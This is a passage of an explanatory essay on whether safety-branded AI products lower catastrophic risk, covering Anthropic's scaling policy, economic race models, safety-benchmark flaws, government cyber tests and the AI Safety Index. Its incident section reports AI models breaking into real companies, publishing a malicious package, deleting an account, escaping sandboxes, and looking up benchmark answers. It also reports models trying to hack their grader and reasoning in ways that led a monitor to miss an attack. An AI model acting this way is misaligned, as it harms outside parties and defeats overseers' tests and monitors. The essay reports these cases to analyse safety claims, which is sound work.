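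Safety frameworks are the clearest example of possible copying. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. The company describes the policy as the first of its kind and says that more than 16 companies had committed to follow safety plans before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Anthropic also credits its policy with pushing OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones, according to a summary in MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such frameworks also became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

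Another possible example is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who checks a company's safety practices with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026. Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord that Amodei says advocated similar steps.

Anthropic went first, but that doesn't prove it caused the others to follow. The companies made their commitments around a series of government summits, so they may have been responding to governments. A safety plan also takes little effort to write. A rival adopting an expensive practice after losing staff or customers to Anthropic would be stronger evidence. Amodei's recruiting story might contain such a case, but he calls the practice only "X" and doesn't name the companies.

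When keeping a safety standard was expensive, at least one rival offered looser terms. Claude was the only model integrated into the military's classified systems during the Pentagon dispute, so Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits gave competitors a valuable opening. xAI reportedly agreed to let the military use Grok in classified settings without restrictions, according to Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety*. OpenAI's deal, however, reportedly kept red lines similar to Anthropic's.

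### The case that Anthropic adds another fast competitor

Amodei concedes that leading the field "also accelerates" it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can also lead the race to the top, and that it pushes its rivals into both races. He thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's standards are far too low. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company can set an example without being in the lead, though a weaker one.

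Mowshowitz likes the recruiting mechanism but thinks it could mislead other companies. Candidates may praise a practice because they think it will help them get a job at Anthropic, and those companies may then overestimate how much researchers care about it.

Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is winning this race. He adds in his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the company's share offering. That is a fair reason to distrust Anthropic to judge its own pace. It doesn't show that the world would be safer without Anthropic, because its researchers and investors might have gone to a less careful company.

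The main disagreement is about this counterfactual, which nobody can observe. The next best evidence is how Anthropic has acted when caution threatened its competitive position.

### The 2026 revision of Anthropic's safety policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). The promise applied regardless of what other companies did. According to GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time.

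Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this promise with two lists for each dangerous capability: what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two lists are similar for chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones and expects to meet the industry standard.

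The industry standard and Anthropic's own plan differ much more for AI that automates AI research. The industry standard calls for a strong argument that such models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic's plan includes ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, tests of Claude's behavior, and published reports with outside review. Anthropic says that it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

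In the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the unconditional promise before the promise had required a pause.

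An appendix says when Anthropic will still slow down because of what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it thinks it has lost its lead |
| Every competitor at or near that level can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does |
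| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close race with at least one careless competitor | No commitment in the appendix |

The last row describes the race that both Amodei and his critics fear. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July, and version 3.4 still lists an appendix on competitors.

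Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, called the revision an announcement that Anthropic is "open for business". But that same week, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract rather than drop its limits on military use. A conditional promise can also be better than an unconditional one if it gives rivals a reason to improve. However, Anthropic requires "strong evidence" about all of its close competitors, which it will seldom have while companies keep their most advanced work secret. The revision mostly supports the critics, because a careless rival can now lower the standard Anthropic holds itself to.

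### Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that the industry must slow its progress on capabilities. One reason he gave was that AI had been improving much faster since the summer, largely because it was helping to build its own successors. He wrote that companies should pursue this process, called recursive self-improvement, "very carefully, if at all".

His other reason was an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

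Amodei thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on alignment, the work of making models' goals match what people want. He proposed embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed by itself to only the first. Evaluators don't slow development themselves, though they can check whether a company keeps a promise to slow down.

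Anthropic's prospectus appeared the next month. Mowshowitz reads it to mean that the company's core business plan is to "close the loop" of recursive self-improvement, and that the company is telling investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Mills quotes the prospectus's warning that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

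The essay and the prospectus do not strictly contradict each other. In November, Amodei distinguished "full" self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding, from the partial automation that AI companies already use. He considers only full self-improvement too dangerous for any company to attempt. But each further step of automation lets a company work faster, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to automate as much as it can short of full self-improvement.

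In November, Anthropic voluntarily delayed one large training run by six weeks and decided, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop more capable ones. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). If Anthropic kept the waiting period throughout the coming acceleration, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic has shown that it will give up some speed, but the delays so far are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei said could make a large difference.

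### A model of the race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. In the main version of the paper's model, three companies compete to lead the market, and a catastrophe caused by any of them would ruin them all. Each chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

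The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. The danger at any moment is

λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

where λ is the hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if it hasn't happened yet. h is the danger of using models as capable as the current ones, v is the speed at which capability is growing, and k is the extra danger per unit of growth, since nobody fully knows a new model's properties in advance. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Both h and k increase as models become more capable.

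For example, suppose h is 4% a month, k is 20%, and the companies cover a tenth of the takeoff each month. With no safety knowledge, the hazard is 4% + 20% × 0.1 = 6% a month. In the paper's main version, a year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies the hazard by e^(−1.03), or 0.36, and lowers it to about 2.1%. Halving the speed as well would lower it to 1.8%, but the companies would then spend twice as long at each level of capability. Delay therefore reduces risk only if the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure.

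If H is the total hazard over the whole takeoff, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 means a 75% chance.

Companies hurry because whoever arrives early is more likely to win the market. A company a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a third if all three are level. It will accept another month of delay only if this lowers H by at least

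N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a company values money that arrives a month later), κ measures how much a head start improves a company's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies, this is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, which sets the same research share for everyone to maximize their joint value, a month of delay has to lower H by only 0.25%. Nobody loses ground to a rival when all of them slow down together.

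| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The model assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so after five years each company has about 1,000 times as much, and a research share of 0.06% doesn't mean a complete halt.

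In the model, adding a third company as careful as the other two raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%, which supports the critics. One objection is that each new company in the model brings its own computers and staff, whereas Anthropic's might otherwise have gone to its rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, addresses this objection by assuming that the industry has a fixed pool of resources. According to Gan's summary, splitting the industry among more companies still shifts resources toward speed. Neither result shows how much safer than its rivals a newcomer would have to be to offset the effect of adding another company.

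### When companies do more safety research

In the model, raising the share of computing power that every company uses for safety from 5% to 10% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 67.5%. Raising it to 25% lowers the chance to 53.6%, or to 4.1% if a common rule also limits speed.

More safety research makes speed less dangerous, so the companies race harder, which offsets some of the benefit. At the 25% level, the companies in the model put all of their remaining computing power into capability research and leave none for customers. No real company could afford this, and it happens only because the model leaves out revenue from customers.

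Sharing safety techniques, as Amodei recommends, has a similar effect. If safety research became 25% more productive for everyone and companies kept developing AI at the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because the companies speed up, it falls only to 66%. The race to the top still reduces risk in this model, but the faster pace cancels about a quarter of the reduction.

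### What one company's restraint achieves

Gan also calculates what happens if one of the three companies slows down and its rivals remain free to respond.

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three adopted that share | Share of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
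| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the benefit comes from the restrained company itself. If it cut its share to 0.06% and its rivals did not respond, the chance of catastrophe in the model would be about 61%. The rivals' response lowers it by only another 4 points, to 57%. They slow down a little because each is already more likely to win, so extra speed gains them less.

By the same formulas, the restrained company's chance of winning the market falls from a third to about 1%, which explains why a company would want its rivals bound by the same rule.

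Even so, the careful company's restraint makes the world safer in every case in the table. Anthropic warns in its revised policy that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. That could still be right if the careful company's safety research protects everyone, or if its rivals are much more reckless, because the model leaves out both possibilities. In the model, rivals may also respond to slight restraint by speeding up when the prize is small compared with the rest of the companies' value.

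### Which numbers are assumptions

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, along with the number of companies and an estimate that strict safety reviews would cut the risk to 40%. These model inputs are forecasters' judgments, not measurements. Gan also assumed the 50% research share, the 5% safety share, the size of the prize and the growth of computing power, then set the value of a head start so that racing companies would choose the 50% research share. The 69 months and the 6% under a common rule are results, but they depend on all of these inputs.

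If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule lowers that chance to 3.8%, so the gap between racing and following the rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of only 5 to 10%, although those estimates do not assume such a fast takeoff. Below about 12%, no value of a head start makes companies choose the assumed research share. Even without a prize, they would race faster than that share implies, because the danger would be too small to restrain them. The finding that companies race faster than they would under a common rule is therefore much more reliable than the 51-month difference.

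The model leaves out revenue from customers, so it cannot directly test whether safety sales slow the race, but two of its variations offer indirect evidence. If a head start matters half as much, the takeoff lasts 29 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. Customers could make a head start matter less by waiting for a safer product instead of buying whichever arrives first. But if the prize grows from half of the industry's value to three quarters, companies put 95% of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81%. A safety brand that makes market leadership more profitable could have this effect.

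### When companies would choose to slow down

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is more optimistic about voluntary restraint. In its model, two companies choose how fast to improve their AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced company's AI exceeds what current safety methods can handle, and more likely as that gap grows.

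Whether the companies race or pace themselves depends on the disaster risk, the speed of safety progress and the profits they earn along the way. They race when these are low and pace themselves when these are high. In between, either behavior can last, and the companies' expectations of each other may decide which one does. Amodei's strategy might work in this middle range, since a leading company's example could change what its rivals expect.

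Higher profits favor caution here, while a bigger prize makes Gan's companies race. These findings are compatible because a company can earn steady profits without overtaking anyone and would lose them in a disaster, but it can win the prize only by beating its rivals. A's maker has a reason to be careful if banks stay with A for years because they trust it, but a reason to hurry if they would leave as soon as B released a better model. Anthropic's income looks closer to the kind that encourages hurrying because, according to Mills, the company told investors that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models.

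Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a rival may secretly be ahead. This is the best argument for embedded evaluators, which don't slow anyone down directly but could let each company confirm that the others are keeping their promises. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators invited in by a company can't impose such penalties.

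## How to tell whether catastrophic risk has fallen

The race models give a probability of catastrophe, but nobody can check it by counting catastrophes, because AI hasn't caused one yet. The four years without a catastrophe since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 are weak evidence of safety. Even if the yearly risk had been 50%, the chance of getting through all four years would have been about 6% (0.5⁴). Ruling out a yearly risk above 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and AI would have to stay the same throughout.

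Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that safety has improved. If safety-branded products cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe would rise only from about 90% to 95%.

Researchers therefore measure things that come before a catastrophe. For deliberate misuse, the expected number of catastrophes a year is roughly

attempts × chance that the safeguards fail × chance that the model's help then causes a catastrophe

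The expected number of catastrophes a year is the number of attempts to cause one, times the chance that safeguards fail to stop an attempt, times the chance that an attempt they fail to stop ends in catastrophe. With invented values of 1,000 attempts, 5% and 1 in 10,000, this comes to 0.005 a year, or an average of one catastrophe every 200 years. Halving one factor halves the risk only if the others stay the same. Incident records are evidence about the first factor, tests of safeguards about the second, and tests of dangerous capability about the third. Company ratings and forecasts are broader judgments.

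### What a model could do

Dangerous-capability tests measure how much harmful work a model can do when testers push it. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports such tests, run by the British and US governments' AI testing bodies on an open-weight model from Moonshot. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 24% for the open model GLM-5.2, according to TechInformed. On 41 tasks involving a component of the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the strongest models in the comparison did so on 20 tasks on average.

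Such a test understates the danger if the testers don't try hard enough or the model holds back, and it can overstate the danger if the model cheats. In August, K3 escaped a test sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and looked up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Even an accurate score shows only what the model can do, while the formula needs how much the model adds to what an attacker can do. Human uplift trials come closer to measuring this, because they compare people who have the model's help with people who don't.

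### How the baseline decides the answer

In October 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training. According to Constantin, the company did not want to extend what freely available models can do. Moonshot also reported that K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks on its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Compared with | Score | K3.1 Pro's 81% is |
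|---|---|---|
| A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% | 9.5 points lower |
| DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 4.7 points lower |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% | 47.7 points higher |

The uncut version is the right baseline for judging the safeguard itself. If Moonshot would otherwise have released that version, the cuts made the release slightly less dangerous. The model now fails 19% of the tasks instead of 9.5%.

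The right baseline for judging what attackers gained from K3.1 Pro is DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which they already had. K3.1 Pro scored slightly lower than V4.1-Flash on this test, but without the cuts it would have scored higher and given attackers something better. That makes the result more impressive than the 9.5 points alone, although attackers can use both models, and one may solve tasks that the other can't.

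Comparing K3.1 Pro with K3 shows whether Moonshot's products have become safer. K3.1 Pro solves more than twice as many hacking tasks as K3, so by that standard they have become much more dangerous. Moonshot's claim that it "cut" the model's hacking skills is true, but a customer who reads only that claim won't learn that the model is still much better at hacking than the last one.

The cuts also seem to have done little to hurt Moonshot's ability to sell the model. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and well ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. But the hacking score applies only to the model as released. Someone who downloads the weights can try to train the missing material back in, and Moonshot can't recall the weights.

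### How often safeguards hold

Tests of safeguards measure how often a model or filter blocks a dangerous request. The result usually applies to a single try, and an attacker can keep trying. If each try has an independent 5% chance of getting past the safeguard, someone who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Lowering the failure rate to 1% lowers that chance to 39%. The developer could truthfully advertise 80% fewer failures, even though the chance of success over 50 tries fell by only a little over half. Banning suspicious accounts helps by limiting the number of tries.

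Some safeguards fail without such persistence. TechInformed reports that the two governments' testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Of these, 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Safety engineers treat risk as likelihood times severity, but only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harm. 81% tested only for risks that researchers already knew about, and only two looked for unforeseen ones.

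To get closer to likelihood, Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common those requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, refused 97.8% of prompts about self-harm and 84.8% of sexual ones. In a sample of real conversations, self-harm accounted for 0.05% of queries and sexual content for 5.93%. The formula therefore gives about 1 failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 9 per 1,000 for sexual content, roughly 800 times as many. (The paper's table has a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't match its own inputs.)

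This number would be close to zero for a biological weapon, because hardly anybody asks for one. It also has to be multiplied by severity, or the worst harm would look least important.

### When a safety score measures capability

A safety score can also rise without any work on safety. Richard Ren and colleagues tested for this in 2024 in *Safetywashing*, in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense.
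2. They combined the 12 scores into one capability score, using the weights that best captured the differences between models. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed.

For the last step they used Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. ρ ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. If two rankings of four models differ only in the order of two neighboring models, ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

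| Benchmark | What it is supposed to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Human oversight of AI on long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 0.82 |
| ANLI | Resistance to trick questions | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Matching human preferences | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Human oversight of AI on expert science questions | 0.78 |
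| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to misuse | −0.31 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Lack of social bias | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not flattering the user | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

The top six benchmarks in the table failed as measures of safety progress, because a company could have raised its scores on all of them by training a more capable model. The bank would still benefit from fewer wrong answers, but capability research would have provided that benefit anyway. The results at the bottom of the table showed that more capable models contained more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Training a more capable model could therefore improve a company's truthfulness score while making the model more dangerous.

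Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks had this problem. They also warned that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good, since a useless test could also have a low correlation.

Those models are now old, but later studies have found new problems. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks that claim to measure the same kind of safety often ranked the models quite differently. One bias benchmark, BBQ-accuracy, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for a new commercial model.

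Tests of AI agents have similar faults. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) examines R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of agents' work and decides which are unsafe. A model that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time. The headline score combines those two figures, giving this model 2 × 1 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69. Five of 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

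On another benchmark, AgentHarm, Wang and colleagues scored each agent's safety by how little of a harmful task it completed. The small model Llama-3.1-8B scored safest of the 18 they compared. An agent that tries to do harm and fails gets credit for safety under this rule, so its score could get worse as it becomes more competent.

Small differences between scores may also be due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. On a test with 100 questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. If assistant A scores 90% and assistant B scores 86%, the bank shouldn't conclude that A is safer.

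### What testing missed in 2026

Better scoring can't show how a model behaves in a situation that nobody thought to test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and find hidden information. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access.

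- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted an account.
- An internal research model broke into other organizations' accounts, then stopped when it realized they were real.
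- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, couldn't because of a fault in the test software, and broke into someone else's machine.

Anthropic said its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet.

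Anthropic's experiments with Opus 4.7 show how an ordinary test could miss the problem. When Anthropic replayed parts of the attack, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of reruns. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed this. A banner saying access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 would therefore have scored perfectly on a test that included such a prohibition, but a bank that gives an agent a job won't always think to list everything the agent mustn't touch.

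Anthropic then built simulated versions of the situation and ran other models through them.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in a capture-the-flag test | Tried to escape its sandbox in other coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 on both tests. It did better than the older Opus 4.6 on one and worse on the other, so the choice of baseline matters here too. These rates don't predict behavior in ordinary use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke misbehavior. In the simulation, the models also did serious harm only after correctly deciding that at least part of the situation was fake.

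Anthropic also checked whether its safeguards would have caught the original incidents. Fable 5's cybersecurity filters would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterward would probably have missed the Mythos 5 attack. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as unreal. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

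Despite its reputation for caution, Anthropic had failures similar to those of its main rivals. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes. Meta confirmed a case of its own, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google's models got into three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorized actions by Mythos 5 in a test that deliberately gave the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

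### Why incident counts mislead

Records of incidents and near misses have an advantage over tests because they describe events that really happened, but they include only what somebody noticed. Anthropic found its first three break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts. A fourth was in transcripts which that search had missed. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A developer that never looked could have reported no incidents, so a careful company can easily have the worse record.

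A developer's interpretation of an incident can also change. In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, based on the models' statements that they thought they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that let them continue, and that it should not have relied on their statements about what they believed.

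Misuse records have the same weakness, because a change in the number of cases can have more than one explanation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including biological misuse. These cases show that people attempt such misuse. But if the number doubled next year, attempts might have doubled or Anthropic might have become twice as good at catching them, and if it halved, attackers might have given up or switched to an open model that nobody monitors.

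### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives AI companies school-style grades for safety. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts graded nine companies. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for three of the six areas.

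| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | D | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | F | D |
| xAI | F | D− | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D− |

"Existential safety" is the area closest to catastrophic risk. It covers a company's strategy for extreme risks, its controls on models it uses internally, and its safety research. No company scored above a D+ in this area. The overall grade is a plain average of the six areas, so a company can make up for weak plans to prevent a catastrophe by publishing its documents. If Anthropic raised its D+ to an A, its overall score would rise only from 2.66 to about 3.1, a B.

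The Index mostly rates companies' conduct. The Future of Life Institute calls the 37 criteria "indicators of responsible conduct", and they include protecting whistleblowers, signing voluntary commitments and answering the institute's survey. The main exceptions are a company's incident record and its scores on safety benchmarks. One of those benchmarks, HELM Safety, averages the scores from five tests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines whether one of the five, HarmBench, measures a single trait.

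A company that behaves responsibly can still pose a high risk, because the danger also depends on how capable its models are and how many people use them. DeepSeek got an F, but it had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose which companies to grade. Anthropic got the best grade after building Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser. Anthropic may well be more responsible than DeepSeek and still add more to the total risk.

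The institute admits that it relies mainly on public information and can't verify what companies report. For example, it leaves out how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose this. It also stopped collecting evidence on June 3, eight weeks before Anthropic disclosed the first break-ins. The break-in by the early version of Opus 4.6 had happened in January, but even Anthropic didn't know about it at the time.

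Changes in grades between editions are also hard to interpret. OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, but the institute had added indicators for military use and major incidents, which may explain part of the drop. The Index is more useful for tracking promises. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

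### What forecasts add

A forecast can cover what the tests leave out, including rivals' reactions and dangers nobody knows how to measure. But it reflects people's beliefs, which differ widely. AI researchers' median estimates of 5 to 10%, for example, are far below the 75% in Gan's race model.

Experience can't settle this disagreement soon. Forecasters are often scored by the square of their error, so lower scores are better. After a year without a catastrophe, a forecaster who predicted a 5% chance scores 0.0025, and one who predicted 10% scores 0.01. Even if 10% was exactly right, the forecaster who predicted 5% will score better nine years out of ten.

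Forecasts are more useful for judging a single measure, because the forecaster has to say what would happen with it and without it. For example, Lifland estimated that Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would slow AI development only slightly. The estimate could be wrong, but others can check the reasoning and see what the measure is supposed to achieve.

### Judging a safety-branded product

A buyer, investor or regulator can ask the same questions about any safety-branded product. The table applies them to three measures from earlier examples. The answers about risk in the last row are judgments because no test measures risk directly.

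| Question | Kimi K3.1 Pro without hacking data | Claude Fable's biology filter | ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the claim? | The model is less useful to attackers than it could have been | The model won't help make biological weapons | Outsiders will find it harder to steal data through the assistant |
| What harm does it cover? | Cyberattacks on outsiders | Mass-casualty misuse | Leaks of the customer's own data |
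| What is the baseline? | The uncut model, DeepSeek's model or Kimi K3, each with a different answer | The same model without the filter, and the help available from other models | ChatGPT with the mode turned off |
| What is the evidence? | An in-house test of the model before anyone retrains it | Mostly Anthropic's own tests | OpenAI's account of which functions it limits |
| What happens to total use? | Anyone can download the model, so nobody can count its uses | Wider use does little harm if the filter holds, but the revenue pays for stronger models | Cautious businesses may use AI more |
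| What do rivals do? | DeepSeek's stronger hacking model remains available | Several developers added similar safeguards in 2025, before Fable existed | They may copy it to win business customers |
| Does catastrophic risk fall? | Probably, compared with releasing the uncut model, but not compared with releasing nothing | Probably for biological misuse, but the effect of the extra revenue is unknown | Hardly at all |

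## Rules that could tie safety sales to lower risk

Without rules, a company can earn more from an empty safety claim than from a real one. In the earlier example, a safety claim brings in $50 million. Assistant A's maker gains $30 million by proving that its safeguards work, while assistant B's maker gains $45 million by faking the claim if nobody punishes it. Penalties, audits, liability, insurance and purchasing rules can all narrow that gap, but most of them work better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes.

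### Penalties for false statements

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, prohibits companies that train frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it (text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a model that evades control.

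Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. With each new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The law sets no minimum level of safety for the frameworks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) says the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they handle the risks.

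The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026). If B's maker has a 20% chance of getting caught, one such penalty lowers its expected gain from an empty claim from $45 million to $44.8 million. A court would have to find 225 violations to eliminate the expected gain. The law also prohibits smaller frontier developers from lying about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause applies only to large companies.

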